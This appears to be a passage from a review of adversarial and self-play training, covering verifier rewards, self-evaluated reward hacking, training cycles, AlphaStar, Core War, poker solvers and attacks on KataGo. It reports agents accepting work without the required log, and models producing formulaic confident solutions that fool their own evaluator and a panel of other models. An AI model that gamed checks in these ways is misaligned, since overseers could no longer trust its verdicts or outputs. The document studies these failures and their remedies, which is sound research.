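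Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability $p$. A matching verdict earns 10 points, so accepting without the log earns $10p$ on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$. Accepting therefore earns more whenever $p > \tfrac12$. These agents solved about 87 percent of their tasks, so an agent that followed the rule and rejected work without the log was usually told its verdict was wrong. No agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but all of them had done so by the sixth. Both agents accepted in 65.0 percent of episodes overall. Stronger models had the same problem. In data from an earlier study, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 82.0 percent.

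An obvious response is to punish an agent for accepting bad work. Let a correct acceptance earn 1 point and a wrong one cost $1+\lambda$, while a rejection earns 1 point if the work was bad and costs 1 if it was good. Accepting unchecked work still pays when

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The extra penalty has to exceed about 11 at $p = 0.87$, but it has to exceed 196 at $p = 0.99$. As the agents become more competent, it gets harder to make checking worthwhile by punishing bad outcomes.

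Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depends on evidence. An agent without the log earned 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, whether or not the work was good. With the log, it earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Joint acceptance fell from 65.0 to 1.0 percent of episodes, and the share of tasks solved barely changed. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent for an untrained agent in the same position.

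The result was less complete in a setting where the log could be sent. Acceptances without the full log fell from 47.5 percent of verdicts to 33.0 percent. The rate stayed that high partly because the test for a complete log requires a nearly verbatim copy. The test is a simple program that compares text, so neither agent can pass it by claiming that a log has arrived.

### Truth in the reward or truth in the data

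Designers can use an outside check to reward answers or to decide which tasks enter training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied these two uses separately. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, alternated between writing tasks as the proposer and attempting them as the solver.

1. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and states the output it expects.
2. A gate decides whether the task enters the training pool. With the gate on, the program must run and produce the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters.
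3. The solver predicts the output 16 times for each task.
4. Both roles collect rewards and the shared weights update.

The solver earned reward either for matching the program's real output ("truth") or for agreeing with its own other attempts ("agreement"). Under agreement, an answer that 12 of the 16 attempts gave earned 12/16. The proposer always earned one minus the solver's success rate, which was measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

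Pu and colleagues also built a synthetic language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer. The table gives final accuracy for the seven configurations.

| Proposer measured by | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Coding | Synthetic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Truth | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
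| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On coding, whatever the rewards, training worked in every version that had the gate and collapsed in all the others, though the collapses had different causes. A solver rewarded for agreement does best by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Once all 16 attempts match, the reward can't increase, so training doesn't correct the answer even if it is wrong. Without the gate, these solvers reached almost perfect agreement and almost zero accuracy within about 200 steps.

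A solver rewarded for truth failed because the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, the display of decimals or side effects. There was often no stable answer to learn. The synthetic language can't produce such tasks, and there the solvers rewarded for truth stayed near their starting accuracy. The solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so ambiguous programs can't fully explain their collapse. (The test on the synthetic language had only 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The improvements to around 0.6 are therefore uncertain, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are not.)

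When the solver was rewarded for agreement, checking the proposer against the truth sped up the collapse on coding. Pu and colleagues explain that such a proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge more quickly. Nothing makes them converge on the right answer, so better tasks only make the attempts agree sooner. This may not hold generally, since on the synthetic language the version with the truth-checked proposer finished with higher accuracy than the version without the check.

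Small leaks in the gate were also harmful. When it admitted 5 percent of the tasks it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and truth in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy hardly moved. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 percent but fell to 0.004 at 40 percent. Even then, a broader average over several tests looked normal, so designers watching only that average would have missed the collapse. Comparing the training reward with real outputs would have revealed the problem much earlier.

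Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than designing the reward. Their results support this for coding with a small model, but the gate itself checks against an outside source of truth. It confirms that a right answer exists without revealing that answer to the solver. This was apparently enough to make agreement a useful guide, presumably because the model's most common answer is often correct on well-defined tasks.

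### Task-setters that profit from impossible tasks

The proposer in that experiment received the most reward when the solver always failed, which it could easily arrange by proposing a program with unpredictable output. The impossible mazes that Dennis and colleagues observed have the same cause. They found a similar result with a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary applied forces to its joints. When they removed the limits on those forces, an adversary rewarded only for the robot's failure drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, leaving it no successes to learn from.

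Their method, PAIRED, instead rewards the task-setter with the regret, which is the margin by which a second agent, the antagonist, beats the learner. Impossible mazes therefore give no reward. Regret can also favour easier mazes over harder ones. Suppose agents score higher for reaching the goal quickly, and only the antagonist can solve either of two mazes. The long maze might then give a regret of $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$, and the short one $0.9 - 0 = 0.9$. The task-setter therefore does best with the easiest maze that the learner still fails. Once the learner can solve it, the regret disappears and the task-setter has to find something harder.

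Skills learned through PAIRED carried over to mazes designed by people. In Labyrinth, one of these mazes, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for failure and none for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent of trials, and the other two groups never succeeded.

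Training on regret can settle into a mediocre stable state. Suppose the learner and the antagonist can both solve only trivial mazes, and the task-setter builds only those. Neither the task-setter nor the antagonist can do better by changing alone. A harder maze would not increase the task-setter's reward, because both agents would fail it, and the antagonist would gain nothing by learning to solve harder mazes, because it never meets one. The main theorem of Dennis and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the task-setter and the antagonist make the best possible response together. Under that assumption, the learner minimises its worst-case regret. In the experiments, the mazes kept getting more complex, so training did not get stuck on trivial ones.

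Another approach uses no antagonist. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has one model write questions about documents, answer them and verify the answers. The reward for a question is highest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all or none do. An impossible question therefore gets no reward, but an ambiguous one still can. If a question has two equally plausible answers and the model picks between them at random, about half its attempts will match the reference answer and the question will get the full reward. Regret has a similar weakness when outcomes are random, since the antagonist can outscore the learner by luck.

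### Shared blind spots and outside truth

Changing the payoffs does not help much against the shared blind spots that Wang and colleagues warn of, because the checker can't recognise the error. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports a failure of this kind. Its method, RLME, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems without showing it the answers. After each solution, the same model was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

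At first this worked almost as well as training on the true answers, and accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or declaring that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". These solutions apparently exploited a tendency to agree with confident statements.

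A panel of different models did not prevent the failure, which suggests that this tendency is not peculiar to one model. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the model's own verdict with those of three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The learner found phrasing that most of the panel accepted. Adding checkers therefore offers limited protection when they share a weakness.

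Showing the evaluator the correct answer on a small share of the training problems worked much better. At 10 percent, accuracy stayed stable, and at 1 percent it declined slightly but did not collapse. The researchers suggest that these examples keep the evaluator's judgments tied to correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help, because it gives a large penalty when the evaluator catches a wrong solution. If the evaluator knows the answer and gives a wrong solution a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, the reward is −9.2. Checking 1 percent of problems this way lowers the average reward by 0.092, which nearly cancels the 0.104 that the learner would gain by raising the evaluator's confidence from 90 to 100 percent on all the others. Sparse checks might therefore protect less well under a reward with a smaller maximum penalty. The result also comes from one small model and problems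 with simple numerical answers.

The reward still has to use the labels correctly. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model both to solve science questions and to write procedures for checking solutions, using labels for 1 to 10 percent of the questions. A procedure that passes every correct solution earns a reward equal to the fraction of wrong solutions it rejects, so one that approves everything earns nothing. A procedure that rejects everything normally loses a point, but under the formula as written, it earns the full reward if none of the solutions to a question is correct. Singh and colleagues closed the same kind of loophole by requiring a correct program in every pair.

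In a second stage, He and colleagues train on questions without labels and treat a solution as correct if it passes, for example, more than 80 percent of the checks. They reward variety among the checks because permissive or repetitive ones can agree without distinguishing good solutions from bad. Variety makes a shared mistake less likely, but if most of the checks contain the same mistake, the second stage will reward solutions that repeat it.

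## Cycles in which both sides adapt and neither improves

A real exploit may come back even after an adversary exposes it and the learner closes it. The fourth premise, that closed exploits stay closed, fails if training is cycling, which means that each version beats the last but there is no overall gain. This happens with generators that move from mode to mode.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game that allows such cycles. Its "beats" relation is non-transitive, because scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors loses to rock. Suppose the learner plays rock and the adversary finds paper. The learner switches to scissors, which fixes that weakness. The adversary then moves to rock, the learner to paper, the adversary to scissors, and the learner back to rock. Both sides have adapted correctly at every turn, but the learner is again playing rock and can again be beaten by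 paper.

### The smallest continuous case

Neural networks change in small steps rather than jumping between pure strategies, but they can still cycle. In one simple game, the learner chooses a number $x$ to minimize $f(x,y)=xy$, and the adversary chooses $y$ to maximize it. At $x=0$ the product is zero whatever the adversary does, but the learner becomes more exploitable as $x$ moves away from zero, because the adversary can gain by choosing a large $y$ with the same sign. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives this game from a Wasserstein GAN whose two networks are linear.

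If both sides follow their gradients at once with step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_t.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at $(1,0)$, the players move to $(1,\,0.1)$ and then $(0.99,\,0.2)$. As $y$ grows, the learner pushes $x$ down through zero. The adversary then does better with a negative $y$, so the learner pushes $x$ up again. They complete a full circle about every 63 steps. Squaring and adding the two updates gives

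$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ at each step, or about 1.64 over 100 steps. Almost every update improves a player's result against the opponent's current position, yet the pair moves away from equilibrium. A smaller step size slows this drift but doesn't reverse it.

If the players take turns, so that the adversary responds to $x_{t+1}$ instead of $x_t$, they circle the solution forever without spiralling outwards. The quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ never changes, and the distance from the solution stays between about 0.98 and 1.03. According to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), most people who train GANs use alternating updates, even though much of the theory concerns simultaneous ones.

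The extragradient method removes the circling as well. Each player takes a provisional step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient from its original position. Each player therefore responds to where its opponent is about to be. The squared distance changes by a factor of $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$ per step, so after 100 steps the distance is 0.61 of its starting value. Unrolled GANs also use lookahead, but only for the generator.

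The extragradient method needs two gradient computations per update, so Gidel and colleagues also tested a version that needs only one because it reuses the gradient from the previous provisional step. Their methods improved two standard measures of image quality by 4 to 6 percent on CIFAR-10. This gain is fairly modest, which suggests that circling is only part of what makes GANs hard to train.

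### Skill and cycles in the same game

The game $xy$ contains nothing but cycles, while most contests also reward skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate the two. Write $\phi(v,w)$ for the margin by which player $v$ beats player $w$, for instance the probability of winning minus one half. A game is transitive if every player has a rating $f$ and the margin is the difference in ratings:

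$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

A game is cyclic if every player's margins average zero over all opponents, so that wins against some cancel losses to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game defined by such margins is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. When there are finitely many players and all count equally, a player's rating is its average margin, and the cyclic part is what remains of each margin after subtracting the difference between the two players' ratings.

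Self-play, in which a program trains against its own latest version, works if the transitive part of the game dominates, because beating the latest version then implies beating all the earlier ones. In a perfectly transitive game, the opponent wouldn't need to adapt, because players rank in the same order against any fixed opponent. Upgrading the opponent still helps in practice, since a program that already wins nearly every game gets almost no gradient to learn from. An adaptive adversary therefore keeps training at the right difficulty without changing what the program has to learn.

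### Reading a table of every version against every other

Cycling is easy to miss if designers compare each version only with the one before. The usual check is to save versions during training and play all of them against each other. In this made-up example, each number is the percentage of games the row's version wins against the column's version.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average |
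|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 30 | 40 | 70 | 46.7 |
| Version 2 | 70 | – | 30 | 50 | 50.0 |
| Version 3 | 60 | 70 | – | 30 | 53.3 |
| Version 4 | 30 | 50 | 70 | – | 50.0 |

Each version beats its predecessor in 70 percent of games, but version 4 beats version 1 in only 30 percent (bottom-left corner of the table). Under the Elo rating system used in chess, three successive 70 percent advantages would give version 4 a 93 percent win rate against version 1. If training had improved the program consistently, every number below the diagonal would be above 50.

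Each winning margin can be split into a part due to skill and a cyclic part. A version's rating, which measures skill, is its average margin against all four versions, counting zero against itself. The ratings of versions 1 to 4 are −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 0 percentage points. Version 4 beats version 3 by 20 points but is slightly weaker overall, with a rating 2.5 points lower, so the cyclic part of its win is 22.5 points.

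Real tables are usually less extreme. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trained agents to play simulated badminton, later versions beat earlier ones, with some exceptions.

Averages can also mislead. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives an example in which strategy A beats 499 of 500 opponents and strategy B beats 498. The average puts A first even if B beats A. The paper instead recommends a "dominance tournament", in which a new champion counts as an advance only if it beats every earlier champion that counted as one. This tournament also needs far fewer games.

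Scores recorded during training can't replace such a table, because a flat score can hide progress. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations. Their scores against each other stayed fairly stable because each side's gains offset the other's. But both sides had improved, as the researchers found when they tested robots from every 10,000th generation against opponents from past and future generations.

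A table can show only those cycles that occur among the versions it contains. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, a player who knows only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. In training, the missing strategy might be an attacker that neither side has produced.

### Where in a game the cycles are

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that in games people enjoy, cycles are most common at middling skill, where many styles of similar strength counter one another. There are few cycles at either extreme, because very bad players lose to nearly everyone and very good players differ little in style. If height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies in cycles, the game looks like a spinning top.

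Their argument includes a proof that these cycles can be enormous. Suppose each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through its moves while either player could still win. Then there can be $2^n$ strategies that each signal an identity, look up the intended winner of the pairing in a shared list, and play to produce that result. The list can specify any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. In Go, each player can signal about 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half of the board, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody would choose to play these strategies, and the proof doesn't show that training would run into them.

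The experimental evidence is more relevant to training. Czarnecki and colleagues built roughly 1,000 players for each of nine real games, using search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They then ran a simple learning process that starts with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaces the oldest member with the weakest available player that beats the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size the process reached the strongest player in almost every game.

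This supports training against many opponents at once, but the benefit depends on the game. In the Disc game, a mathematical game with no transitive part, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget between several battlefields, the number of strategies needed keeps growing with skill. The scarcity of cycles among the strongest strategies may also partly reflect how the strategies were sampled, because strong search programs in small games tend to find the same moves. That scarcity also doesn't make strong players safe, since even superhuman Go programs have lost to weak opponents trained specifically to beat them.

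If the hypothesis is right, a learner that starts out strong needs fewer opponents because it begins above the widest part of the top. This would favour systems that first learn from human examples. The hypothesis is harder to apply to attackers and defenders with different roles, because both the split and the spinning top concern symmetric games. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude GANs from their framework for this reason.

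### Forgetting, disengagement and overspecialisation

In 1990, in an early use of coevolution, Daniel Hillis evolved sorting procedures against lists chosen to be hard to sort. The resulting procedures were much better than those he got with random lists. Later attempts often stalled. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) defines three failures besides cycling.

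Forgetting means that a player can no longer beat an opponent it once could. This is the most direct violation of the fourth premise, and it can happen without a cycle. A defender that hasn't met an old attack for a long time is no longer rewarded for resisting it, so random changes can erode the defence.

A player overspecialises when it learns to beat some opponents and neglects the others. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021), this is more likely when a task has several separate parts.

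Disengagement occurs when one side gets so far ahead that it always wins. Every member of the losing population then scores zero and every member of the winning population scores one, so selection can't favour the better members of either. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrate this with two populations of 25 strings, each made of 100 zeros and ones. All strings start as zeros, and the string with more ones wins. When mutations on both sides are equally likely to produce a one or a zero, competition drives both populations to the maximum of 100 ones. When three-quarters of mutations on one side produce ones, but only a quarter on the other, the populations disengage. Without selection, random mutation pulls the favoured side towards 75 ones and the other towards 25, so even the winner ends up well below 100.

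One remedy is to stop rewarding total victory. "Reduced virulence" replaces a player's win rate $x$ with

$$\frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2},$$

which is largest when $x = v$. With $v = 0.5$, a player that wins half its contests gets the full reward of 1, and one that wins all of them gets nothing. The live-music discriminator that stopped learning whenever it got too far ahead relied on the same principle. The designers must choose $v$, however, and the right value may change during training.

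### Training against the past

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep old opponents. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, trains each new version against an equal mixture of all the previous ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that starts with rock next adds paper. Paper is also the best response to one rock and one paper, so the player adds it again. Once the history contains enough paper, scissors becomes the best response, and later rock does. The proportions move towards the equilibrium of a third each. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture always converges to an equilibrium.

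However, the guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the latest version. Each new version in the example still plays a single move and loses every game to one of the others. Similarly, in $xy$ with alternating updates, the average position approaches zero while the players continue to circle. To benefit from the guarantee, designers would have to deploy a random choice from the saved versions, but they usually deploy the last one.

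Keeping every old opponent also takes a lot of computing resources, and can take training time away from current weaknesses. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes this concern about the "hall of fame", an archive of the best opponent from each generation. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano found in 1998 that testing against ancestors reduces cycling, but warned that as the archive grows, players increasingly adapt to past opponents.

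Recent experiments give conflicting results on whether training against older opponents is worthwhile. In ShuttleArena, agents that met only recent opponents stopped improving after about 3 million training steps, while agents that continued training against a broader range of past opponents kept improving until 5 or 6 million. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found a small effect in the other direction in a card game. Agents trained against their current version won 43.5 percent of games against the strongest test opponent, compared with 40.6 percent for agents trained against saved versions. The learner could already punish the old versions' mistakes, so it learned little from playing them. That experiment had a limited training budget, and it tested the agents against three fixed strategies, which might not reveal forgetting.

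The choice of co-evolution method may affect the speed of progress more than whether progress happens. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared four methods of co-evolving predators and prey. All four led to overall progress in the long run, but they differed widely in how fast it came and how often it reversed.

### Policy-space response oracles

In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which choose the mixture of old opponents more carefully. In the version that Balduzzi and colleagues call "response to the Nash", each round has four steps.

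1. Play all the saved agents against each other and record the results in a table.
2. Compute the equilibrium of that table, which is the mixture of agents that no saved agent can beat on average.
3. Train a new agent to beat this mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the collection.

Starting from rock, the first new agent plays paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two is paper alone, and the next agent plays scissors. The equilibrium of all three is to play each a third of the time, which no new agent can beat. The method finds every strategy in two rounds, whereas fictitious play adds a second copy of paper in the second round. Fictitious play is the special case in which step 2 gives every agent equal weight.

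But training stops once the collection contains the equilibrium, even if it lacks strategies that would exploit weak opponents better. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore trained each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against the agents it already beats or ties, so that it would build on its strengths. In rock-paper-scissors, training agents against the opponents that beat them, which seems more natural, reduces variety because it makes rock more like scissors and paper more like rock.

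Balduzzi and colleagues tested this method on Colonel Blotto, with three battlefields and ten coins, and on a similar game with continuous choices. Both games are highly cyclic. The method beat ordinary PSRO and fictitious play, which performed about equally well, and plain self-play did worst. That comparison counted only the final agent from self-play. When all its earlier agents were kept too, self-play slightly outperformed both fictitious play and ordinary PSRO at Blotto, but it still came last in the other game. In Blotto, self-play had apparently produced useful strategies and then lost them, and saving them recovered most of the benefit.

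### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, applied these ideas on a much larger scale. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate human games. They then trained 12 agents together for 44 days in a "league" of almost 900 players, including frozen copies of earlier agents.

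The three main agents, one for each playable race, spent 35 percent of their games in self-play and 50 percent against past players. The remaining 15 percent went to past exploiters and to old main players that they could no longer beat. Training thus looked explicitly for forgotten skills. When a main agent $A$ met past players, it faced opponent $B$ with a probability proportional to

$$\big(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B]\big)^p.$$

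Suppose $p = 2$ and the agent beats three past players 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. It then plays about 1, 28 and 71 percent of these games against them, respectively, whereas fictitious play would give each a third. The agent spends few games on easy opponents, but an opponent gets more games if the agent starts losing to it again.

The other nine agents were exploiters. Three main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their current weaknesses, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. The researchers periodically reset them to the version that imitated humans so that they would look for new weaknesses, which in effect added fresh attackers throughout training.

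The researchers tested the choice of opponents in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and no exploiters. They measured playing strength by Elo rating against a set of test agents, and forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
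| All past versions equally | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, mostly hard ones | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half latest version, half hard past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the best mixture of current and past opponents, which corresponds to losing 53 percent of games against it. Yet it usually lost to at least one of its own earlier versions. Training only against past versions prevented those losses but produced much weaker players, as critics of the hall of fame had feared. Training against the mixture prevented the losses and still produced strong players.

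Adding main exploiters to the best mixture raised its Elo rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. A measure that compares whole leagues, each playing its best mixture of players, rose from 6 to 35 and then 62 percent. Some of these gains may come from the extra computation the added agents used. Human data mattered even more, since the Elo rating was only 149 without it. This fits the idea that starting high on the spinning top makes the cycles easier to manage.

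In the full league, the equilibrium mixture consisted mostly of recent players, which is good evidence that the main agents were not cycling. The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of human players on the public server. But they played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how well someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

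### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and evolve competing programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A warrior can overwrite its opponent's code, copy itself or start many processes at once. It scores points for as long as it survives, and more if its opponents have stopped running. The simulator determines the winner, and neither side can influence the result except by playing. Warriors written by people serve as an outside test of the evolved ones.

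The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and proposed changes to existing ones. A search method called MAP-Elites grouped warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best one in each group. When the researchers removed this grouping, performance fell, especially in later rounds. Variety among the kept warriors therefore helped the search within a round, separately from any variety among opponents.

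In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate 1,000-iteration search against each of 294 human-written warriors, keeping the opponent fixed throughout. Nearly all the human warriors (96.3 percent) could be beaten or tied by at least one evolved warrior. On average, though, each evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9 percent of them. That was far better than the 1.7 percent beaten by a warrior the model wrote in one attempt, but the evolved warriors had still clearly overfit to their fixed opponents.

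In the second experiment, the opponents changed. Each run started from one of 96 human warriors. In every round, the search produced a new champion that had to defeat the champions of the last $K$ rounds. With $K=1$ it faced only its predecessor, and with $K=10$ it faced all its predecessors. The researchers then tested the champions against 317 human warriors not used in training, and defined generality as the share of these that a champion beat or tied.

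Average generality rose over the rounds for every value of $K$, and one champion beat or tied 84.5 percent of the human warriors. Across the 96 runs, the champions' results against human opponents became more alike, although their code did not. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. The fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

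There were 77 percent fewer three-way cycles with ten past opponents than with one. Memory therefore reduced cycling, as it did for AlphaStar, but didn't eliminate it.

The rise in generality at $K=1$ is perhaps the more surprising result, because those runs contained many cycles. When a game has both a transitive and a cyclic part, successive champions can beat one another in a cycle while all of them get better against outsiders. Neither a cycle in the table nor a run of wins over predecessors is therefore enough to show whether training has worked.

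However, even the runs with $K=1$ had some memory, because each round's search began with all the previous champions in its archive, though new warriors had to fight only the latest one. Useful code from earlier rounds could survive even if it was no longer needed to beat the current opponent. Later champions also came from more total search than the warriors in the first experiment. The experiment doesn't separate these advantages from the effect of changing opponents. A comparison that used the same total search against one fixed opponent would help separate them.

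## Self-play programs that are strong but easy to beat

The fifth premise is that resistance to the adversaries met in training carries over to new ones. Games are the fairest test of this premise because the payoff rule in poker or Go matches the true aim. If a program trained by self-play still loses badly to a new opponent, the payoff rule can't be the cause.

### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

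In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let $u(\sigma,\tau)$ be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy $\sigma$ against an opponent who uses $\tau$. Let $v$ be the game's value, which is the player's average payoff when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of $\sigma$ is

$$\text{expl}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau),$$

or how far the player falls below the game's value against the worst possible opponent.

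Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1, and the value of the game is 0. An opponent who always plays rock breaks even, and one who always plays scissors loses a quarter of a point per game on average. Always playing paper earns

$$\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac14(-1) = \tfrac14,$$

so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses evenly among the three moves has an exploitability of zero.

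The opponent who always plays paper is a much worse player by this measure, with an exploitability of 1, but still wins this match. Ordinary results can also hide the weakness, since the player who favours rock breaks even against anyone who plays each move equally often.

### Poker, where self-play nearly reached zero

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program that learned through self-play to play heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Cepheus is almost impossible to exploit.

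Cepheus learned by minimising regret. If a player in rock-paper-scissors plays rock and loses to paper, paper would have scored 1 point more and scissors 2 points more. The player adds these regrets to a running total for each move, then chooses moves in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative. After this one game, it would play paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds. With $|A|$ available moves and a gap of $L$ between the best and worst payoffs, the average regret after $T$ games is at most

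$$L\sqrt{|A|/T}.$$

For rock-paper-scissors, that is about 0.035 points per game after 10,000 games. If each player's average regret is at most $\epsilon$, then when both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by switching to another strategy. As in fictitious play, the average strategies approach an equilibrium even if the players' current strategies cycle.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies this procedure separately at every decision point in a larger game. Cepheus used a faster variant, CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) prove in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that CFR+ keeps the guarantee for the average strategy. In practice, the latest strategy also approached equilibrium, and Bowling and colleagues used it instead of the average after finding that the average was more exploitable. The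 theorem does not cover the latest strategy, but they could use it safely because they could calculate its exploitability.

After 68.5 days on a computing cluster, the program would lose an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game to a perfect opponent (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). If that opponent played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

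The same calculation revealed weaknesses in older programs that did not show up in match results. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than the 2008 version against Cepheus, a near-perfect opponent, losing 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per game instead of 22.5. But a best-responding opponent, which targets a program's weaknesses, could win 441 thousandths per game from the 2009 version, compared with 267 from the 2008 version.

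### Why the guarantee does not cover Go

CFR stores a regret for every action at every decision point, which for limit hold'em would have taken 262 terabytes without compression. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many to store this way, so a Go program uses a neural network that generalises from the positions it was trained on. The theorem doesn't limit the network's error on positions that self-play rarely or never reaches.

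Go is too large a game for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability exactly, so Go programs can't be checked the way Cepheus was. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) explains that training an attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the attacker wins, the program is exploitable, but an attacker that fails may just not have trained for long enough. A game's size alone doesn't rule out strong results, since other methods that aim for an equilibrium have scaled to the board game Stratego, whose game tree is far larger than Go's.

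### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo, which trains by self-play, was the strongest open-source Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search then explores possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

Wang and colleagues trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. An attacker could only make legal moves, but during its search it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, because the goal was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. Each attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

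The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When the researchers added a rule against premature passing, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. At 4,096 visits, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.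 The researchers estimated that the attacker had used 14 percent as much computation as KataGo, though a later estimate was 10 percent.

The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones. People have since used similar attacks against several other leading programs.

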